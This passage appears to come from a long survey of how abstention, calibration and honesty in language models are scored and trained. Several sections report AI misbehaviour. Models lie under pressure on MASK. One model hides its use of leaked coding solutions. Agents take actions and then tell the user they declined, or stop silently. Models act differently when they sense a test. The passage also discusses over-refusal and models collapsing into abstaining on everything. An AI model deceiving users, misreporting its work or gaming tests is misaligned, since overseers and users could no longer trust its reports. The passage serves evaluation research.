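In Albright's forced-choice tests, examiners would rate every comparison on an eight-point confidence scale, from highly confident that the sources are the same to highly confident that they differ. This gives seven possible cut-offs instead of the two in a test with an inconclusive option.

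For each cut-off, the tester plots the share of same-source pairs identified against the share of different-source pairs wrongly identified. The area under the curve measures how well the examiner tells the two kinds of pair apart, however cautious the examiner is. Scurich and Albright recommend collecting confidence ratings for all judgements and calculating a measure of discriminability for each examiner. This measure differs from the AUROC in the table above, which measures how well a system tells its own right answers from its wrong ones.

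Albright would also use the ratings in court. A test with known sources would show how often a particular examiner is right at each level of confidence, and a jury could use that record to interpret the examiner's confidence in a real case. The jury, rather than the examiner, would then decide how much confidence is enough.

The record may not hold for harder evidence, which is the weakness of this plan. In Albright's own model, if corrosion made cartridge cases harder to compare and the examiner kept the same cut-offs, accuracy at a given confidence would fall. Albright thinks experienced examiners may adjust their cut-offs, because eyewitnesses' confidence has predicted their accuracy about equally well under good and bad viewing conditions, but accepts that this needs testing.

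Testers can't assume that a language model's confidence will be equally reliable on different kinds of questions. In tests by Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, the larger models had almost no calibration error on multiple-choice medical questions, but all 12 models had calibration errors of 49 to 84 percentage points on SimpleQA.

### Doubt placed on "I don't know"

A single probability doesn't show what the system thinks is likely if its answer is wrong. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, gives the example of two models answering a question whose correct answer is C:

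| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

Both models give C a probability of 40%, but Model 1 puts most of the rest on wrong answers and Model 2 puts most of it on "I don't know". Burns's Distributional Correctness Score is

(p_correct − p_wrong) × (1 − p_don't know),

where p_wrong is the total probability of all the wrong answers. Model 1 scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. A tester can also weight correct and wrong answers differently.

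The distinction matters if the model picks its reply at random according to these probabilities, because Model 1 would then answer wrongly 59% of the time and Model 2 only 21%. It matters less to a user who gets the answer "C, 40%" from both.

Burns tested six fairly small models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Every model had a negative average score on six of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of general knowledge where its accuracy was 67.8%. So models can often choose the right option while still giving the wrong ones a lot of probability.

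The score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model thinks C has a 60% chance of being right and D has a 40% chance. Reporting those probabilities earns an expected 0.04 points, while putting 100% on C earns 0.2. The best strategy is to put everything on the most likely answer if its chance exceeds 50%, and otherwise to put everything on "I don't know". A system that tried to maximise its score would therefore behave as it would under an ordinary penalty of 1 point, and its responses would lose the extra detail about its doubts.

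Calibrated probabilities make sense even for questions with fixed answers. Someone who doesn't know a person's birthday, for example, can sensibly give each date a probability of 1 in 365. Burns argues that calibrated probabilities aren't the goal because answers are fixed rather than random, but that isn't a convincing reason to give them up. Burns's score is more useful for diagnosing models that haven't been trained on it than as a target for developers.

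### How well models' stated confidence predicts correctness

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about synthetic financial documents, asking each model every question three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. A user who accepted any answer with at least 90% confidence would have accepted all of them, including the 21 marked wrong.

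Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. In the same condition, its answers with at least 90% confidence had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, the average confidence of such answers was 93.5%, and 88.9% were right. Its lower ratings were less accurate. Across the two conditions, only about 65% of its answers with 80% to 89% confidence were right.

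These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong over details such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the condition with irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisional corrections to the grading lowered that share to about 50%.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence was generally more informative when models stated it after answering rather than before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC rose from 50% to 79%, though the gains on factual recall were modest. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own performance in tasks for embodied agents, such as robots. The AUROC ranged from 53% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of judgement.

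*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several 2025 frontier models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures. The "constant" column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its average accuracy.

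| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Constant | Average threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 84% | 0.178 | 0.246 | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 30.8% | 78% | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.047 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 66% | 0.327 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 56% | 0.436 | 0.248 | 0.055 |

Only GPT-5 clearly did better than it would have by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Claude's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but poor calibration cancelled the benefit. Claude ranked second on the Brier score and last on the average threshold score, because the Brier score doesn't penalize it for knowing fewer answers. All four models still had average threshold scores above zero, so users with evenly spread thresholds would have been better off with the models' answers and confidence than with constant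 abstention.

### Objections to relying on stated confidence

One objection to scoring stated confidence is that a model may not act on it. Moon tested small models with prompts that set a confidence threshold for answering. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. If they had acted on their stated confidence, they would have answered every question above the threshold and none below it.

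This doesn't matter much if a separate program applies the threshold, as in Moon's external-threshold test. It matters more when a model acts on its own, for instance by editing files or sending messages, because a good confidence score doesn't show that the model will stop when it is unsure. Stated confidence in such tasks can also be badly wrong. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that agents stated near-maximum confidence on attempts that failed. Testers should therefore also measure what the agents do.

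Another objection is that people read words rather than probabilities. A model could report 30% in a box that only the tester sees while sounding certain in its reply. The tester would then give it credit for doubt the user never saw. A product can partly solve this by hiding answers whose confidence is below the user's threshold or by showing the doubt in another form. Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest highlighting uncertain claims within a longer answer. Only a study of users can show whether such highlighting helps readers make better decisions.

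Free-text answers create a more technical problem because they have no fixed set of options to divide the probability among. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues avoid this by asking only for the probability that the model's answer is correct. The Brier score then works for any answer that a grader can mark right or wrong.

Using the Brier score alone lets a model get a perfect score by deliberately giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The average threshold score prevents this. If a model honestly states its chance q of being right, its expected score is q × q − q²/2 = q²/2, which is highest for the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The same method can handle questions that have no answer if the model can reply "this question has no answer" and give that reply a probability.

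Long answers are still hard to score because they can be partly right. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that errors often occur together, so multiplying the probabilities can be misleading. A tester can instead score each claim separately, but someone has to decide what counts as a claim and check every one.

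## Whether declining to answer counts as honest

The scores discussed so far mostly measure *reliability*, or whether a system's answers are right and its doubts well placed. *Honesty* is whether its statements match what it believes. A model that repeats a wrong date from its training data is unreliable but honest, while one that knows the right date and gives a wrong one to please the user is dishonest. Saying "I don't know" can be unreliable if the model is being too cautious, or dishonest if it does know the answer.

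People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but testers can use a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as believing something if it answers a neutral question the same way each time and its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a driver heading for the French capital to Paris. In this sense, a model knows the answer if its belief is also true.

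### Four ways of not answering

Suppose a customer asks a laptop maker's chatbot whether the battery in their model has a known fire risk, and it does.

| | Does the chatbot know? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere "I don't know" | No | "I don't know." |
| False "I don't know" | Yes | "I don't know." |
| Open refusal | Yes | "I'm not allowed to discuss battery safety." |
| Vague reply | Yes | "Battery safety depends on many factors, and we test all our products." |

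The sincere "I don't know" is honest, but the false one is a lie because it misstates what the chatbot knows, even though it makes no claim about batteries. The two replies are identical, so a grader who sees only the reply can't tell them apart.

The open refusal is honest as long as the reason the chatbot gives is true. The customer learns that the chatbot is holding something back and can ask someone else. Refusing may still be wrong, since a laptop could catch fire, but it wouldn't be dishonest.

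The vague reply is harder to judge because every word of it may be true, but most customers would wrongly take it to mean that the chatbot has heard of no particular problem. A reasonable test of honesty is therefore whether a reply would give a sensible listener a false belief about what the system knows or has done. The open refusal passes this test, unlike the vague reply.

### The case for a stricter standard

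On a stricter view, an assistant lacks candour whenever it fails to disclose something, because people rely on it to tell them what matters. A customer who asks about a battery and gets an open refusal learns no more about it than one who gets a vague reply.

Some developers' tests tend toward this view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an automated audit with "dishonesty-related" measures. These include refusals and heavy hedging on controversial topics, and failing to mention facts the user would clearly find important. Anthropic also gives its models coding tasks with the solutions left somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Its final message may contain nothing false, but the user will naturally assume the model worked out the fix.

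The stricter view is right about the leaked solutions, because staying silent about them creates a false belief. But it is too strict about open refusals. A hospital chatbot that won't tell a caller another patient's diagnosis is keeping a confidence, and the caller knows it. Whether a system owes someone an answer depends on who is asking and what is at stake, and a tester should score that separately from honesty.

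Even an open refusal can reveal the answer. If the laptop maker's chatbot says "no known risk" about every safe model and refuses only for the dangerous ones, users can infer from a refusal that a model is dangerous. To keep the secret without lying, the chatbot would have to refuse to answer about the safe models too.

### How existing tests score the four replies

*TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, counts an answer as truthful if it "avoids asserting a false statement". "No comment" and "I don't know" both qualify, even when the model in some sense knows the answer. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would score as perfectly truthful, so the test also measures whether answers are informative. This solves the always-abstain problem in the same way as reporting coverage. But the test's definition of truthfulness treats "I don't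 know" as making no claim, when it does make a claim about what the model knows.

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's statements when it has a reason to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, test agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They check whether an agent recognises that it shouldn't go ahead, and whether it tells the user so.

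| Reply | Ordinary accuracy test | TruthfulQA | MASK | AgentAbstain, when abstaining is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere "I don't know" | 0 | Truthful, uninformative | Not a lie (no belief) | Pass |
| False "I don't know" | 0 | Truthful, uninformative | Not a lie (evasive) | Pass |
| Open refusal | 0 | Truthful, uninformative | Not a lie (evasive) | Pass |
| Vague reply | 0 | Truthful if nothing in it is false | Not a lie (evasive) | Fail |

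The last column assumes that an agent that says "I don't know" also makes clear that it isn't doing the task. None of these scores distinguishes a false "I don't know" from a sincere one. MASK comes closest because it records whether the model has a belief, but its main score gives a model with no belief the same credit as one that evades.

### How much of the MASK score is evasion

Each of MASK's 1,500 scenarios gives the model a reason to assert a falsehood. In one type, the instructions privately supply the facts and encourage the model to tell the user something else. In another, the model must continue a draft that already contains false claims. Ren and colleagues run each scenario once, then ask the model about the same fact neutrally three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. A model whose neutral answers conflict counts as having "no belief".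 Ren and colleagues skip the neutral questions when the instructions supply the facts.

A grading model identifies the position, if any, that each reply takes on the fact, and a program compares the positions. The reply is honest if it matches the belief, a lie if it contradicts it, and evasive if it takes no position. On 150 examples, this procedure agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time.

The published honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Honest replies, evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief therefore all earn full credit, and a model that evaded every question would score 100%. The table shows six of the models that Ren and colleagues tested. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

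| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Published-style score | Honest share of honest replies and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 27.5% | 21.5% | 51.0% | 78.5% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
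| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best published-style score in the full results but the lowest share of honest replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks eighth on the published-style score and first if only honest replies earn credit.

It would be unfair to call all of Llama 3.2 1B's 73% evasion. Its neutral answers were right only 23% of the time, so it may have had no stable belief about most of the facts. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, held a correct belief on 72.1% of the scenarios. It therefore lacked a belief on at most 27.9%, and at least 22% of its replies must have been evasive. It lied about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but answered honestly less than half as often.

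In the comments on a LessWrong post also called *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed the measure in the last column, arguing that evasion is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades should count as never lying, at least in the sense of asserting falsehoods, but added that MASK also marks lies of omission as evasion, although they "still manipulate what the user believes". The researchers had also tried excluding cases where the model had no belief while keeping the evasive ones. They didn't make this their main score because each model would then be judged on a different set of scenarios.

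The counting rule also affects one of MASK's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but had lower honesty scores, with rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60. Small models lack beliefs more often, and those cases can't be counted as lies. When Ren and colleagues dropped them, the correlation between computing power and honesty was weaker but still negative. The post therefore claims only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, not that it gets worse.

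The best fix for MASK would be to publish the share of replies in each of four categories (honest, lie, evasive and no belief) and to divide the evasive replies into open refusals, vague replies and claims of ignorance. If a model has a stable belief but claims ignorance, its "I don't know" is false, and the data needed to find these cases already exist.

### More recent MASK results

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 scenarios that aren't public. Its top models score about 96%, but that score includes evasive replies and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25% to 35% of results across models. If that range holds for the top models, they answered honestly in only about 61% to 71% of the scenarios.

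Anthropic's models also score well. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Opus 4.6 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt pushed it to. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false and judged the request "low-harm".

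The same model had a net score of 57 on the closed-book questions of AA-Omniscience, ahead of every other Claude model except Mythos 5. A developer who tracked only reliability would have missed the decline in honesty.

Some of those moon-landing replies might not count as lies under xAI's rule. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results on "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. The dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These figures are comparable with each other but not with anyone else's MASK scores. The exemption for role-play is sensible in principle, since an actor's lines aren't lies, but the grader has to decide what is obvious, and someone who later reads the reply without the instructions may believe it.

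Scoring choices can affect whether a company releases a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, describes an xAI framework that set a 50% limit on a model's dishonesty rate. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a reported rate of 71.9%. A limit like this means little unless the framework also specifies how to count evasion and role-play.

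### Agents that stop without saying so

An agent can abstain by doing nothing, and the user may not notice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task is nearly identical but contains one reason to stop, such as a file labelled as the 2024 version of a policy when the official register lists the 2025 version. An agent must get both tasks right to earn credit for the pair, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%.

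To pass a task where it should abstain, an agent has to refuse openly or ask for clarification. The researchers check its final message for this and check its log for any action it shouldn't have taken. The results for those tasks were as follows:

| Took the action? | Told the user it was declining? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

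Only the runs in the top row pass. Counting the 17.8% of runs in which the agent silently took no action as failures is debatable, because these agents avoided the harmful step. Giving them full credit would raise the overall pass rate from 59.9% to 77.7%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that partial credit leaves the ranking of models essentially unchanged, but full credit would help some models much more than others. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 37.6% of its runs. Models with openly available weights did so in 21.7% of theirs, compared with 15.8% for closed models. Full credit would therefore shrink the closed models' lead on these tasks from about 9 percentage points to about 3.

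A silent stop is a success if the tester wants to know whether the agent did damage, but a failure if the tester wants to know whether the user can rely on the agent's report. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill and hears nothing about a problem will probably assume that the bill is paid. The silence is misleading, but it may not be deliberate, since an agent that got stuck or lost track of the task could leave the same log. Reporting silent stops separately is therefore better than giving them partial credit.

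The 2.6% in the bottom row are more worrying because these agents took the action and then told the user they were declining. On tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the runs where it should have abstained. Some of these messages may not be lies. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory, and an agent that admits to the cancellation is reckless but honest. A grader who read only the final messages could still count these runs as abstentions.

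Agents are easier to check than chatbots in one respect, because evaluators can read a log of what an agent did but have no such record of what a model knows. Covertly poor work is a separate problem from abstention, because the system submits what looks like its best effort, with no sign that it held back.

### Testing a claim of ignorance

A tester who suspects a false "I don't know" can ask for the same fact in other ways and compare the replies. The tester can remove any role or instructions that might discourage an answer, or change the format, for instance by offering four options or setting a task that requires the fact. The tester can also use scoring that favors answering, for example by giving points for a correct answer and no penalty for an error, as in a forced-answer rerun.

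With the laptop chatbot, the tester could remove the company's instructions and ask about the battery, or ask the chatbot to sort five laptops by whether they have a known fault. If it repeatedly identifies the faulty laptop, its "I don't know" was probably false. If the instructions contain the safety notice, the tester already knows the chatbot had the information.

A correct answer in a new format may be luck. Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 200 questions and then gets 110 of them right when it has to choose among four options. Blind guessing would give about 50. If k is the share of answers that the model knows and it guesses the rest, then

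k + (1 − k)/4 = 110/200,

so k is 40%, or about 80 questions.

Even that doesn't show that the model was hiding 80 answers. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and a model may likewise find an answer only when the options prompt it. The tester therefore needs a comparison group. If the 200 questions were about the company's own products, the tester could repeat the test with questions about other companies' products, which the model has no reason to avoid. If k is also 40% for those questions, the change of format explains the result. If k is only 10%, something is suppressing answers about the company's products.

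Replies also vary by chance. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 40%, whatever the prompt. If a tester asks each question once under pressure and once neutrally, the model will say "I don't know" under pressure but answer correctly when asked neutrally in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases, which looks like a false "I don't know". The reverse will be equally common, so only a difference between the two rates is evidence that pressure has an effect. Requiring three correct neutral answers, as MASK does for consistency, lowers the rate of false alarms to 0.4 × 0.6³, or about 9%.

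Repeating the pressure prompt can also reveal a good deal of lying that a single run misses. When Ren and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26.6% to 42.1%.

Small wording changes can alter how often a model abstains without changing its motives, as in Moon's study. The tester should therefore try several neutral wordings and several that apply pressure before concluding that pressure changed the abstention rate.

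"I don't know" is also imprecise. A model that is 60% sure of an answer could reasonably give it on one occasion and decline on another. Collecting a stated probability with the neutral answer helps, because "I don't know" is much more suspicious from a model that elsewhere gives the answer with 95% confidence. Most abstentions probably don't withhold an answer the model knows, since GPT-5-mini got few extra answers right when Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain.

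Another option is to ask the model whether its earlier reply was true. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up designed to remove the pressure to lie, and its self-reports matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But they left out evasive replies, so the result doesn't show whether a model would admit that an "I don't know" was false.

All these methods work only if the system reveals, under some prompt, that it is withholding something. A system that withheld a fact consistently, or that behaved differently whenever it detected a test, could pass. Models do respond to signs that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis linked test awareness to a specific choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

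A developer can also compare a model's answers with its internal activity. Anthropic uses a tool that translates this activity into text, and a second model searches for places where the translation differs from what the first model wrote. In an early version of Mythos 5.1, this search found replies that left out a caveat the model seemed to treat as important. The translations may be inaccurate, and most of the transcripts came from conversations already flagged by monitoring, so the findings don't show how common such omissions are. But the method could catch a false "I don't know" that the model repeats under every prompt.

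## What models learn when abstention is rewarded in training

Developers choose and train models using scores much like the ones testers publish, so a model can learn the behavior that a flawed scoring rule rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Developers often give 1 point for a correct reply and 0 for anything else, which amounts to training on overall accuracy. This may help explain why reasoning training lowered abstention in AbstentionBench.

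### How the rewards set the incentive

Suppose a model writes eight replies to one question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions. A common training method, GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the group average:

| | Correct 1, anything else 0 | Correct 1, abstention 0, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correct reply, relative to average | +0.75 | +1.25 |
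| Abstention, relative to average | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong reply, relative to average | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The first rule discourages abstaining as much as it discourages wrong answers. The second, a three-valued reward, encourages abstaining on this question, but it would have discouraged abstaining if four replies had been correct and two wrong, because the average reward would have been +0.25. With an error penalty of L, abstaining scores above the average when the fraction of answers that are correct is below L/(1 + L), which is the usual confidence threshold.

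A model's accuracy also changes during training, so a penalty that is too high at the start may not remain too high. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model that, before training, was right on 70% of the school maths problems it answered. With a penalty of 2.9, the model needed 75% accuracy for answering to score better than abstaining. It passed that level within 40 training steps and kept answering. With a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90%, but its accuracy reached only 80% and 77% in two runs.

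### TruthRL and the answers it gave up

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the three-valued reward to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows the results for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it could read retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
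| Abstentions rewarded like errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with training for accuracy alone, training with the three-valued reward produced about 4 fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining at random would have removed more correct answers than wrong ones, so the model had learned to abstain on many of the questions it was likely to get wrong.

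The result held on three other sets of factual questions, although the drop in correct answers was sometimes larger. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, correct answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and wrong ones from 73.7% to 15.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model abstained only 2.7% of the time and got slightly more right than before training.

Training a model to imitate abstentions worked much less well. For comparison, the researchers found questions that the model never got right in 256 attempts and trained it to answer them with "I don't know". It then abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right without this training.

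Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding abstentions. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 6.1 correct ones. This isn't a training failure, because those rewards favor answering only when the model is at least 75% confident, and only about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right.

### How a model can learn to abstain on everything

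If a model gets most of its training questions wrong, answering loses points on average, so training makes the model less likely to answer. If it could adjust to each question separately, it would keep answering the ones it gets right. But the same network handles every question, so learning to abstain on hard questions can make it abstain on easy ones too. Once the model rarely answers, it gets little training signal from the questions it would have answered correctly.

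*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a model can get stuck. If the model answers with probability a, the reward's effect on its tendency to answer is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 50%, but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Developers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that pull too. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

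The researchers then observed this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained on a mix of trivia questions hard enough that answering everything lost points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%, so training on the hard questions had made the model abstain on the easy ones.

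A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten training steps, and started again only after more than 6,000. But the researchers had chosen the mix of questions to cause this collapse, and the model had to use its first word to either answer or refuse. The results might differ if models could refuse in free-form text.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, saw something similar on logic puzzles, where the model reasoned before it answered or abstained. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 but returned to 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped training around step 80 could have mistaken the temporary jump for the final result.

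Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. This explanation fits the runs with retrieved documents better than those without. Without documents, the Qwen model trained for accuracy got only 35% of CRAG questions right, yet the TruthRL version still answered a third of the questions. So it isn't fully clear when collapse happens. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent it by adjusting the reward for abstaining during training if a search agent refuses too often or too rarely.

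### One model for each penalty, or one model told the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult maths problems, each with a different penalty. The table shows three of these copies, and some of its figures are calculated from the others.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
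| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Training with a penalty of 1 led to 5 fewer wrong answers and 1 fewer correct answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 led to about 9 fewer wrong answers but about 26 fewer correct ones. That trade is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but it would be a bad one for most homework help. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers trained models on medical questions and tested them on a different medical dataset.

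They also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt, varying it between 0 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained only at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better, which suggests that the varied-penalty model had treated much of the variation as noise.

Wu, Liu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they put a random confidence threshold in each training prompt. Their model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and refused too often even at a threshold of 0%, where it should always have answered. Moon's imitation training didn't produce consistent behaviour at unseen thresholds either.

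In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace Wu, Liu and colleagues' failure to the way GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four wrong replies and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1 for wrong replies, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong replies end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain correct replies, wrong replies and abstentions, and these groups were rare.

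He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that large penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, though its accuracy still fell short of 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, whose questions concern obscure facts, it scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, as did a 30-billion-parameter version.

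### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* with a method called RLCR. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence in either case. This reward is exactly twice the average threshold score described earlier, so the model again does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

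Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with the same model trained only for accuracy:

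| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Six other datasets, accuracy reward | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

RLCR raised AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it did more than lower confidence across the board. This ability was almost as strong on new kinds of question, although calibration was much worse there. The model lost almost no accuracy, except in a variant that first imitated 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. After training on maths, that variant got 43.8% right on other subjects, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for accuracy. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made it forget some of what it had learned earlier.

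Wu, Liu and colleagues succeeded with nearly the same reward after their threshold prompts had failed. They trained their model only on maths, but its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 56% to 70%, while its accuracy stayed at about 6%.

Che and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to report confidence on the same question mix that had previously led it to stop answering. This time coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, because the model had to answer during training and a program applied the threshold afterwards. They gave correctness twice the weight of the Brier term. With equal weights, an answer that has probability p of being right, and is honestly reported as such, scores p² on average. That score barely rises with p when p is close to zero, so the model has little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so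 the result may not hold for confidence stated in words.

Relying on stated confidence doesn't always give the best score, however. In Mohamadi and colleagues' maths tests, the separate models scored higher than an RLCR-style model at every penalty above zero, especially at high penalties. A developer who knows in advance how heavily errors should be penalised may therefore do better to train with that penalty directly.

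### Training and testing with the same score

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used the same scoring rule to train and test Qwen3-14B. At a threshold of t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, an error lost t and an abstention earned 0. They trained the model at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%.

They compared reinforcement learning with two filters that left the answering model unchanged. One used the model's calibrated estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The other, a learned selector, was a copy of the model trained separately to predict which answers were right. Scores in the table are points per 100 questions.

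| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Share of answers wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
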